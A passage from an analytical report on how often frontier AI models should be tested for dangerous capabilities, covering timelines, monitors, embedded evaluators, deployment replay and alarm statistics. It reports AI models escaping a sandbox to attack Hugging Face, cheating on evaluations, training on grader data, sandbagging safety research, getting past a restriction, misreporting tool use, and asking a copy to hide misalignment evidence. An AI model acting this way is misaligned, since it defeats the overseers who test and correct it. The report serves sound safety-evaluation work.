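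The argument for compounding is that progress can accelerate even if models lack a great researcher's judgment. According to Favaro and Clark, ideas on the scale of the Transformer arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, work that models already do well. If people choose the directions while AI does the rest, each researcher directs far more work, and the resulting models can take on a larger share of it.

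*When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on an expert workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. Some observers saw the growing use of AI at leading companies as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

A more specific disagreement is over how soon a shortage of computation for experiments would slow progress, since automation doesn't by itself supply more chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks such a shortage might not slow an acceleration in software until its late stages. Epoch AI replies that progress would stall much sooner if labor and computation are complements, meaning more of one is of little use without more of the other.

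A small calculation shows how much depends on this. In Cotra's model, labor can partly replace computation, so a hundred times the labor makes algorithmic progress ten times as fast. Suppose instead that the speed of algorithmic progress is the harmonic mean of labor and computation, each measured relative to its level before automation:

speed = 2 / (1/labor + 1/computation).

If computation stays at its baseline of 1, four times the labor makes algorithmic progress 1.6 times as fast, and unlimited labor can at most double its speed. Overall progress could not exceed 1.5 times the baseline pace unless training computation also grew faster. The sixfold buffer with a fourfold trigger would therefore still be sufficient under full automation, provided tests took no more than a month and elicitation was good.

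METR's October estimate is some evidence against a limit as strict as 1.5. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before, and faster growth in computation does not explain it, the limit must be higher. But the interval around the estimate starts at 1.3, so a limit of 1.5 is still possible.

The supply of chips and electricity limits computation, and therefore progress too. Anthropic says progress might stall for this reason, or because good research judgment might not come from scaling up current methods. It considers a stall unlikely because nothing it can measure has slowed down so far. But several of its measures have saturated and would not show a slowdown clearly, which weakens this evidence.

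Human review can also limit how much AI speeds up development. According to Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that have not sped up cap the speed of the whole. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project finishes at most twice as fast. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck as engineers have merged more code.

A company can remove that bottleneck much more easily than it can fix a shortage of chips. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code. Anthropic checked past incidents on its Claude website and found that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them. Mowshowitz infers from the August report that people no longer do most of the company's internal code reviews. Handing more reviews to Claude could speed up research even if the models didn't improve, but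 it would also remove a human check on what they produce. The developer would know about the change as soon as it decided to make it, months before the effect could show up in a capability index, and could immediately move its next test earlier.

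## How long tests take and what limits their frequency

A developer that sees progress speeding up can start its next test earlier, but it still has to wait for the results. The earlier calculations assumed that a test takes a month, which records from 2025 and 2026 suggest is realistic for a careful round of testing. Automated tests alone take days, while the most thorough outside assessments have taken two to three months.

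### Preparing and running the tests

Testers first need tasks that the newest model can't do. METR rates its software tasks by how long they take people, mostly by paying contractors to complete them. Calibrating a 20-hour task therefore takes at least 20 hours of skilled work, however many computers METR has. In November 2025, METR had very few tasks that long. It gave five examples, three partly built and two hypothetical.

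Human comparison groups can take even longer to assemble. One of Anthropic's biology tests compares models with 57 specialists whom Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, has tested since 2018. Replacing tests that have become too easy is also slow. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that models had saturated most of its autonomy tests, and it introduced CoBench in August. Testers can do this work between rounds of testing, but only if they correctly guess how capable the next model will be.

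Testers also need somewhere safe to run the model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment that summer and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Staff elicit a model's capabilities by trial and error, studying failed attempts and rewriting their prompts. Mistakes in the setup add more time. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens of text at once, even those that could handle a million. It reran the tests for an earlier model, and its conclusions didn't change. It also admitted finding oversights late in the process that could have led it to underestimate Mythos Preview.

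Running the tests can be quick by comparison. METR received an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 4, 2025, and another on November 7. On November 11 OpenAI told METR that the second checkpoint was final, and a day later it warned that a bug might have affected the results. METR reran its tests and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14, ten days after receiving the first checkpoint. It could not begin collecting most of the results it published until eight days into that period.

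More computation speeds up this stage because many attempts can run at once. It helps less within a single attempt, where each experiment may depend on the last. For example, Anthropic gives its models up to 24 hours for some biology tasks. Eight attempts run at the same time take no longer than one, but extra machines won't necessarily make any of them finish sooner.

Limited time affected an outside evaluator's test of Mythos Preview. The model rediscovered four of the five main insights from an unpublished machine learning project, work that might take an experienced engineer up to a week. It missed the fifth partly because the evaluator had time for only a limited number of experiments, so Anthropic treated the result as a lower bound on the model's ability. As models take on longer projects, tests that measure their full ability will take longer.

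### Waiting for people

For its virology trial of Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists 16 working hours over three days to write a laboratory protocol. Participants in an earlier trial had four days. Recruitment and grading take additional time. More than a dozen experts also tested whether the model could help with chemical and biological weapons.

These studies took so long that Anthropic ran them on an earlier checkpoint, then used quicker automated tests to argue that the finished model had comparable abilities. The most realistic evidence therefore came from an older version, and its relevance to the finished model depended on the automated tests. Anthropic again used an earlier checkpoint for most human-run tests of Mythos 5.1. It says it may skip such tests altogether for models that do not advance the frontier.

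Outside evaluators depend on the developer for access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares current practice with the European Union's Code of Practice, which calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, while METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release.

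Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses but usually can't design new tests, build custom scaffolding or repeat failed runs. Deeper access can make up for some of the lost time. For example, evaluators who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words need fewer attempts to get a reliable result. Longer access delays the release, and the model may change so much in the meantime that evaluators end up testing something different from what the developer releases. These arguments come from published documents and discussions with experts, not from an experiment comparing short and long evaluations.

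Frequent releases make the Code's 20 business days hard to provide. Anthropic's system cards for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 are dated June 30 and July 24, 2026, which is 24 days apart. Twenty business days is about four weeks, so an evaluator who spent that long on each model would have had to overlap the tests. Neither model was Anthropic's most capable, which is a reason to test them less thoroughly.

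*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators. More evaluators could divide up the testing, but they would still need access to the final version of a model. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test GPT-5.5's final configuration after OpenAI said it had fixed a flaw in the model's safeguards.

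Writing up and reviewing the results can take longer than running the tests. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 on March 12, 29 days after the report's date. Its review of the automated-research section of the February Risk Report took more than seven weeks. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists two broader risk assessments in 2026, one from February to March and one from August to October. If a developer with a fourfold trigger waited three months for such an assessment, it would need a 6.9-fold buffer even at the baseline pace.

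After the tests, someone has to decide what the results mean. At Anthropic, experts document their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. Narrower decisions can be much faster. Before giving staff an early version of Mythos Preview in February 2026, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to check whether the model might damage internal systems. OpenAI also required an alignment evaluation before using GPT-6 Astra internally.

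| Stage | Documented time | Can more computation shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing saturated tasks | About 6 months from reported saturation to CoBench | Little; people set the standard of comparison |
| Elicitation | Over 3 weeks for custom methods | Partly; staff still diagnose failures |
| Running the model | Up to 24 hours per attempt; about 2 days for METR's rerun | Yes, when attempts can run side by side |
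| Human-participant trials | 3–4 days, plus recruitment and grading | No |
| Outside access | Under a week to 4 weeks | Only the automated part |
| Outside review and writing up | 4 to more than 7 weeks | Little |
| Decision | 24 hours for one internal-use review | No |

### From months to days

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sharply cut its pre-release testing time. Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, and quotes one who thought this was a time to be "more cautious, not less".

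Both outlets relied on the same newspaper report, so they don't confirm each other. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, which is stronger evidence than the account of one unhappy employee.

Four days later, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) cited the company's growing set of automated tests. These may account for some of the time saved, but they don't address the complaint that testing had also become less thorough and had fewer resources. Still, testing time has not shrunk with every release, since METR had four weeks to test GPT-5 that summer.

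### Three days late in 2024

In 2024, Anthropic overran its three-month testing deadline by three days, which staff used to refine how they elicited the model's capabilities. Anthropic judged the risk from the delay to be minimal and said the extra time improved the tests. It then lengthened the testing interval to six months to avoid rushed elicitation and weaker tests.

A three-day delay is a poor reason to lengthen the testing interval from three months to six, since a two-week grace period would have covered it, as would a deadline for starting the tests rather than finishing them. Anthropic could make a better case by citing its staff's workload. If each round takes a month, a three-month interval leaves testers two months to prepare harder tasks and better tools for the next round, while a six-month interval leaves them five.

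Whether the extra preparation is worth the wait depends on how fast models are improving. Under a calendar rule, waiting three more months multiplies the required buffer by 1.7 at the baseline pace, by 3 at double that pace, and by 5.6 at the low end of Anthropic's compounding scenario. The longer interval is worthwhile only if better preparation shrinks the elicitation gap by more than that factor. Adding one typical technique from Davidson and colleagues' survey could justify the wait at the baseline pace, but might not at the low end of the compounding scenario.

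However, the techniques missing from some of Anthropic's 2024 tests were basic, and testers need a checklist rather than three more months to include them. Anthropic began tracking such gaps systematically, which dealt with the problem without a longer interval.

Critics worry that developers are lengthening the intervals between tests while progress speeds up. METR's time horizon grows by about 35% over a three-month interval if it doubles every seven months, but 2.8-fold over a six-month interval if it doubles every four months, as it has more recently. Anthropic's fourfold compute trigger offered some protection against a sudden acceleration until the company dropped it in February 2026.

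Anthropic was right that better tests can justify a longer wait between tests, but that argument gets weaker as progress speeds up. Anthropic had not shown that its testers needed another three months.

### Frequent weak tests and rare strong ones

Repeating a quick test reduces random error, but each repeat misses the same capabilities. If testers never give a model a web browser, ten rounds of testing will miss whatever it can do with a browser. A thorough test misses less but takes longer, so it is run less often, and the developer may have a much better model by the time the next test is due.

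When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. When METR discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

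METR considered none of these numbers robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model could not fully automate AI research. Running the same test more often would not have helped, because METR already had plenty of attempts but couldn't tell how much ability those attempts showed.

METR's output has shifted toward fewer, deeper studies. It lists nine evaluation reports from 2025 and two from 2026, when it also carried out the two longer risk assessments and reviewed developers' reports.

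A developer can also combine the two kinds of test, using quick tests to look for changes since the last thorough one and thorough tests to find what the quick ones miss. OpenAI's expert "deep dives" are meant to do the latter. The combination works only if the developer brings the next thorough test forward after a worrying result on a quick one.

### Using AI to speed up testing

The clearest evidence that AI can speed up safety work comes from red-teaming, in which testers try to break a system's defenses. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests, to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. Between April 20 and September 11, 2026, it ran bug bounties that rewarded outsiders for finding ways past them. It then built an automated red-teaming system and tested it on the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers.

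In October, Anthropic reported that the automated system had beaten the best human submission in 23 of 24 question-classifier pairs and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties, which is at least a sevenfold speedup over any bounty that lasted two weeks or more.

Anthropic designed the comparison and judged the results itself, and it has not yet published the detailed account it promised. The weeks counted for the humans may also include time when nobody was working on the problem. But the system's record is impressive because it was compared with the best human entry each time.

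The comparison tested safeguards, not dangerous capabilities. An attacker knows fairly quickly whether a classifier has let an answer through. Finding out whether that answer would help someone in a laboratory takes much longer. Anthropic's October update includes no similar comparison for such tests.

The virology trial gives weak evidence that AI could replace some human participants. Twelve biologists working with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors in their protocols, out of a possible 18. The model working alone averaged 4.0 over five runs. A developer might therefore use automated runs to decide when to organize a full human trial. But five runs is a small sample, and automated runs can't measure how much the model helps a person or how people respond to its mistakes. In tests of Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while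 others carried them forward.

AI already does a large share of development. Fortune reports that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. It would be hard for testing to keep up if much of it still depended on people. If half of a 30-day round depends on them, AI can't cut the round below 15 days. That would only offset a doubling in the pace of progress. If progress sped up further, models would improve more during a test than they do now.

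### Models that judge their successors

AI already does much of the first reading of test results. METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to look for cheating in 385 attempts by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The monitor flagged 27 attempts, and people confirmed cheating in 14 of them. Reviewers could therefore concentrate on 7% of the attempts, but they still had to check the flags, because nearly half were wrong. Counting the 14 confirmed cases as successes would have lengthened the estimated time horizon by about an hour.

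People find the cases a monitor misses only if they also check attempts it has passed. METR's monitor caught 95% of known cheating by other models, but only 79% of artificial examples in which a model reasoned about deliberately underperforming. A new model may also cheat in new ways. Mythos Preview used two methods that Anthropic had not seen before in its AI research tests. In one, it found the data the grader would use and trained on it. Anthropic's staff manually checked every attempt with a top score.

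Using an older model as the judge avoids having a model grade itself, but the older model may not understand what a more capable one is doing. A newer judge is more likely to understand, but the developer has had less time to learn whether to trust it. OpenAI assured METR that it was not relying on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for critical safety or evaluation work. Relying on models for such work looks more concerning after GPT-5.6 Sol, because the incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

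A model that helps build its successor's tests could also weaken them by doing poor work, leaving the developer with tests that are easier or less revealing than it realizes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, notes a finding that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

Developers can check an AI judge by giving it attempts with known faults and by having people read a random sample of the attempts it passes. More capable models are likely to produce longer attempts that take more expertise to follow, so careful checking will remain slow even when the tests themselves are fast.

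## Continuous testing and its difficulties

With continuous testing, a developer runs quick checks throughout a model's training and use, and runs slow studies only when a quick check finds something worrying. Organizations that favor it describe it differently. Google writes that it can monitor a model's capabilities "throughout the entire lifecycle", but its checks come at particular points, such as the end of a post-training run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues for both testing before deployment and close monitoring during it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, calls for outside evaluators who work inside a developer continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly.

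They share the view that a test of the finished model can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion, since it now has an agreement to work inside OpenAI. But OpenAI's agents attacked while the company was still testing the models internally, so a test before public release would have come after the damage.

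### A quick suite backed by deep studies

In the simplest design, an automated suite tests every checkpoint as soon as the developer saves it. Staff choose an alarm level for each test in advance. If a score exceeds that level, experts conduct a deep study, using harder tasks and better elicitation to find out whether the model has reached a capability threshold.

OpenAI adopted most of this design in April 2025. Each of its "scalable evaluations" has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI treats as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or order a deep dive. A deep dive may involve outside evaluators, experts trying to misuse the model, or laboratory studies of biological work.

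OpenAI requires the suite before each deployment its framework covers, but not on every checkpoint. Running it on every checkpoint would mostly take more computation, because the tests are already automated. Google's optional lighter checks after post-training come closer to the full design. In April 2026 Google also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which mark significant risks at a lower level of ability than its critical levels, so frequent tests can look for earlier warning signs.

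An early warning can lead to deeper testing, as it did with OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI first judged that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of its two thresholds. After gathering more evidence and running further tests, it had concluded by September 1, 2026 that the model met the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating. An uncertain warning is still useful because staff can begin work on safeguards while the deeper tests run, as OpenAI's framework calls for once a model looks likely to cross a threshold.

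If deep studies happen only after alarms, a skill that the suite can't detect will never lead to a study, so OpenAI also plans periodic ones. Automated scores can also need interpretation before they are useful as alarms. For example, METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol varied so much depending on how cheating was treated that the scoring rule alone could have determined whether an alarm went off.

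### Failures that appeared in use

Developers also learn about a model by letting some of their staff use it under supervision. In July 2026, OpenAI described limited internal use of a model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Staff saw kinds of failure that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed.

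Tests designed for models that work for shorter periods can miss what a more persistent model does. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met an obstacle, but this one often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, it worked for about an hour before it got past a restriction, so a half-hour test would have missed this. Other failures were visible only across a sequence of actions that each looked acceptable alone. A test that scores one action at a time can't detect those failures, however often the developer runs it.

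OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. To check the changes, it replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything the monitoring missed to be low-severity. OpenAI also found that better results on the new tests led to safer behavior in real use, which is some evidence that the tests now covered what mattered. But it gave no count of incidents or hours of use, so outsiders can't work out how long a failure typically took to appear.

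Internal use has two drawbacks as a test. First, the model can do real damage while staff are learning about it, which is why OpenAI stresses limited access and the ability to intervene. Second, staff see only how the model handles the work they give it. Their daily work shows whether a model speeds up research, but not whether it can help with a pathogen, because they don't normally ask it to.

### Replaying old conversations

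OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a method for gathering some of the evidence that real use would provide before a model is released. Software removes identifying information from recent conversations with an existing model and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes its own reply in place of the old one. AI graders count known kinds of misbehavior, and an automated audit searches for new kinds. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the released model will misbehave. After release, staff check the forecast by applying the same graders to real conversations.

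OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as lying to users about tools. The median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be either 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the accompanying paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports more mixed results. Among kinds of disallowed content whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, replay's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. Many rates had barely moved, which made the old rates hard to improve on as forecasts. Among the 11 behaviors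 that changed most, replay's forecast was better than the old rate for eight.

One forecast was too low by a factor of about 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2. OpenAI had found that replay would have revealed this behavior before the release of GPT-5.1, so the method could detect a new problem in one model and still greatly underestimate it in a later one. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

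Replay also can't measure behavior rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Replay also isn't a capability evaluation, because it measures what a model tends to do in ordinary conversations, not what a determined person could get it to do. The conversations also reflect what people asked of the older model, and a more capable successor will probably attract harder requests.

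However, developers can use replay before they deploy a model internally, a stage that release-based tests miss. OpenAI forecast how coding agents based on GPT-5.5 would behave by replaying 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used GPT-5.4 as an agent. Repeating the agents' commands on live systems could have been dangerous, so another model simulated the systems' responses. When that model had the original code and records of past responses, a judge could barely tell simulated sessions from real ones. In these tests, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Outsiders can run a less accurate version on public conversations. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data.

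### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is employed by an outside organization but works within the developer's own systems. Anthropic argues in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that people with access like an employee's can watch a model develop during training. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. No standards yet exist for what the evaluators may see or how they should report it.

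By mid-October 2026, Anthropic had also started giving a team from METR employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The evaluators can examine information too sensitive to publish and report their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their reports. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. In the same article, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, cautions that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

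METR had previously worked on weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Deeper access for METR doesn't guarantee that readers see more. For its October estimate of Anthropic's pace, METR saw extensive internal data and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment for much of the argument.

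OpenAI began a narrower program in November, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use. METR's part comes closest to testing throughout training. METR will sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and look for failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

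OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* confirms this for its own six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Transluce must ask OpenAI for any further access, but it can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which can be the company's most capable ones. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

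Projects of six weeks or four months are not continuous, and OpenAI's assessors are studying alignment and safeguards more than dangerous abilities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had a broader scope, but it covered only four weeks of agent use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to each company's most capable internal models. Between the quarterly reports that GovAI recommends, effective compute would still grow 1.7-fold at the baseline pace, or threefold at double that pace. An embedded evaluator can raise a concern sooner, but only with a clear way to reach someone who can act on it, which GovAI also recommends.

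### False alarms in repeated tests

The more often a developer tests, the more false alarms it gets. Suppose a test has a 1% chance of raising an alarm when the model is safely below the alert threshold, and that errors in different tests are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in n tests is

1 − 0.99^n.

The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 41% with weekly tests and 97% with daily tests. Daily testing produces between three and four false alarms a year on average. If each one led to a month-long deep study, the studies would take up about 110 days of staff time a year. Suites with more tests produce more false alarms, and with ten independent tests run weekly, a year without one would be very rare.

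In practice, errors in successive tests are correlated. Two checkpoints saved a day apart are nearly the same model, so if they answer the same questions, a lucky score on the first will probably recur on the second. False alarms therefore come in clusters, which means that more years pass without any, but also that a second alarm does little to confirm the first. Using new questions each time brings the tests closer to independence.

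A developer can raise the alarm level until the chance of a false alarm over the whole year is acceptable, say 5%. The false-alarm rate for each test must then be only 0.1% if tests are weekly, or 0.014% if they are daily. But raising the alarm level also makes each test less likely to detect a real improvement. If the model improves enough to raise its expected score by three standard deviations of the test's random error, a single test with the original 1% false-alarm rate detects the improvement 75% of the time. A single test detects it 46% of the time at the weekly rate and 26% at the daily rate.

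Sequential methods recover some of the lost sensitivity by combining results over time. One of them, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, comes from factory quality control. Staff choose a reference level of ability that is safely below the alert threshold. After each test they calculate z, the number of standard deviations by which the score exceeds what a model at the reference level would get. They then update a running total S:

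new S = max(0, old S + z − 0.5).

Random ups and downs mostly cancel out, but even a small lasting improvement accumulates. If tests run daily and the alarm is set to go off when S reaches 7, the chance of a false alarm in a year is about 5%. The table compares the average time each rule takes to detect an improvement, assuming errors are independent and normally distributed.

| Rule | False alarm within a year | Wait after a small rise (1 standard deviation) | Wait after a large rise (3 standard deviations) |
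|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly, 1% per test | 41% | 76 days | 9 days |
| Weekly, 5% per year | 5% | 387 days | 15 days |
| Daily, 1% per test | 97% | 11 days | 1.3 days |
| Daily, 5% per year | 5% | 236 days | 3.8 days |
| Daily, running total | 5% | 14 days | 3.4 days |

The running total detects a small rise almost as quickly as the careless daily rule, with far fewer false alarms. It is slower to detect a large jump, because one high score is rarely enough to trigger it. If the model keeps improving after the initial rise, every rule will detect the change sooner than the table shows.

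A developer that raised the reference level with each new model would hide the steady growth it was trying to detect. Correlated errors would also build up in the total as though they were real improvement, so staff would have to set the alarm threshold higher.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to continuous testing is that running day-long tests on every checkpoint would take computation away from research. A developer can instead run a small sample of tasks each day and add more when scores start to rise. Keeping a running total makes good use of these small samples. OpenAI says Deployment Simulation needs a one-time investment in infrastructure, after which it reuses existing conversations and graders. Neither approach reduces the resources that deep studies require, so the savings depend on keeping false alarms rare.

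A model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it. Realistic material makes tests much harder to recognize. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from real use or from a test, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, while the figure was almost 100% for traditional test sets. But a test of hacking or weapons knowledge has to contain dangerous requests, which are rare in normal use and so easy to recognize. If a model might be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI plans to use elicitation that overcomes this or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability. Assuming the upper bound would set off alarms earlier and use up more of the buffer.

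Frequent testing also makes tests less reliable. Questions can leak into training data, and staff who see the scores every week may adjust training to improve them. Leaked answers to a capability test make a model look more dangerous than it is. Training on a behavior test can cause a worse error, making a model look safer than it is. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether developers' training has taught models to game alignment benchmarks. To limit these problems, developers can reserve some tests for occasional use or leave them with outside evaluators. Replay has an advantage because people start new conversations every day, which provide new test material.

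Staff may learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. If a model really crosses the alert threshold once a year and daily tests have a 1% false-alarm rate, nearly four out of five alarms will be false. A quick remedy is to repeat the test with new questions before telling anyone. If the two tests' errors are independent, both will give a false alarm on only one day in 10,000, so about 3.6% of years would include one. The tests would still detect a large rise within two days on average. OpenAI faced a similar problem when monitoring its long-running model. It made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious, then tuned it to interrupt people less often. Such tuning is safe only if staff also measure how many real problems the tuned version misses.

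Fast alarms achieve little if decisions still take weeks. If progress doubles in pace, effective compute grows by a factor of 1.4 during a month of deciding, which uses up that much of the safety buffer. The developer can shorten the delay by agreeing beforehand what each alarm will trigger. A confirmed alarm from the quick suite might automatically restrict who can use the model and start a deep study, while executives still decide about release. OpenAI's staff could pause access to the long-running model and restore it later because only a limited group was using it. Cutting off a model that most of a company's engineers depend on would be much harder, which is a reason to settle the rule before they start using it.

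### Which dangers a quick suite can cover

Automated suites work best when a computer can check whether the model succeeded. An attempt to break into a simulated network either succeeds or fails, so a developer can test hacking ability on every checkpoint. Replay works well for detecting misbehavior that is fairly common in ordinary use.

Automated research is harder to track. A test suite can measure how much faster a model makes a piece of code, but not whether it chooses good research problems. OpenAI uses two signs for its Critical level of self-improvement. One is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A developer that waited for this sign would act very late. If effective compute grew ninefold a year in 2024, three months at five times that pace would raise it almost 16-fold. The other sign, an agent that is better at research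 than any human scientist, can appear before progress speeds up that much, so frequent tests should look for it and for weaker versions of it.

A quick test of knowledge can suggest that a model is too weak to help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Once models do well on such tests, only slow trials with people can show how much they help in a laboratory. Harmful manipulation, which Google also tests for, requires human trials too because it depends on how people respond. For these dangers, the automated suite's role is to indicate when the next trial should start.

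### How much buffer remains

Continuous testing removes most of the capability growth that a buffer has to absorb between tests, but the buffer must still cover growth while staff confirm an alarm. The next table extends the earlier calculations, assuming that a daily test suite with a running total takes 14 days to detect a change and that elicitation is perfect.

| Smallest adequate buffer | Baseline | Doubled pace | Compounding, low end | Compounding, high end |
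|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold trigger, one-month test | 4.8× | 5.8× | 7.1× | 27× |
| Daily suite, then one-month study | 1.3× | 1.7× | 2.3× | 16× |
| Daily suite, action on its alarm | 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.3× | 2.4× |

If progress is no faster than the low end of the compounding range, a developer that runs a quick test suite every day could have time for a deep study with less than half the sixfold buffer. At the high end, even a sixfold buffer would not leave enough time for a month-long study, so the developer would have to act on the quick suite's alarm or stop improving the model during the study.

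These savings disappear if elicitation is weak. Missing one technique that gives a fivefold gain raises the smallest figure in the table from 1.1 to 5.4, however often the developer tests. Developers also need time to build safeguards after an alarm, and for biological weapons the relevant delay is still the length of a human trial. So a developer that tests continuously can shrink its buffer for hacking much more safely than its buffer for biology.

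METR's assessment of the models Anthropic had on July 15, 2026 shows why a buffer is needed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published this conclusion on November 5, 113 days after July 15. In that time, effective compute would double at the baseline pace and grow almost fourfold at twice that pace.

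## Legal deadlines, review gates and pauses

METR's November conclusion about Anthropic's July models was out of date mainly because development had continued in the meantime. Lawmakers and developers can prevent this by requiring the assessment to be finished before the next step begins. Current laws mostly apply this requirement to release and publication, and their deadlines don't change when models improve faster. A developer can go further by halting development until its testers have finished, but its competitors may not pause.

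### Deadlines in European, Californian and New York law

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring tests during development. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They agree to run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points they define themselves, based for example on time, training computation or stage of development. They also agree to carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the European market, and to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. At least every six months, they must reconsider the reports they have given the EU's AI Office on their most capable models.

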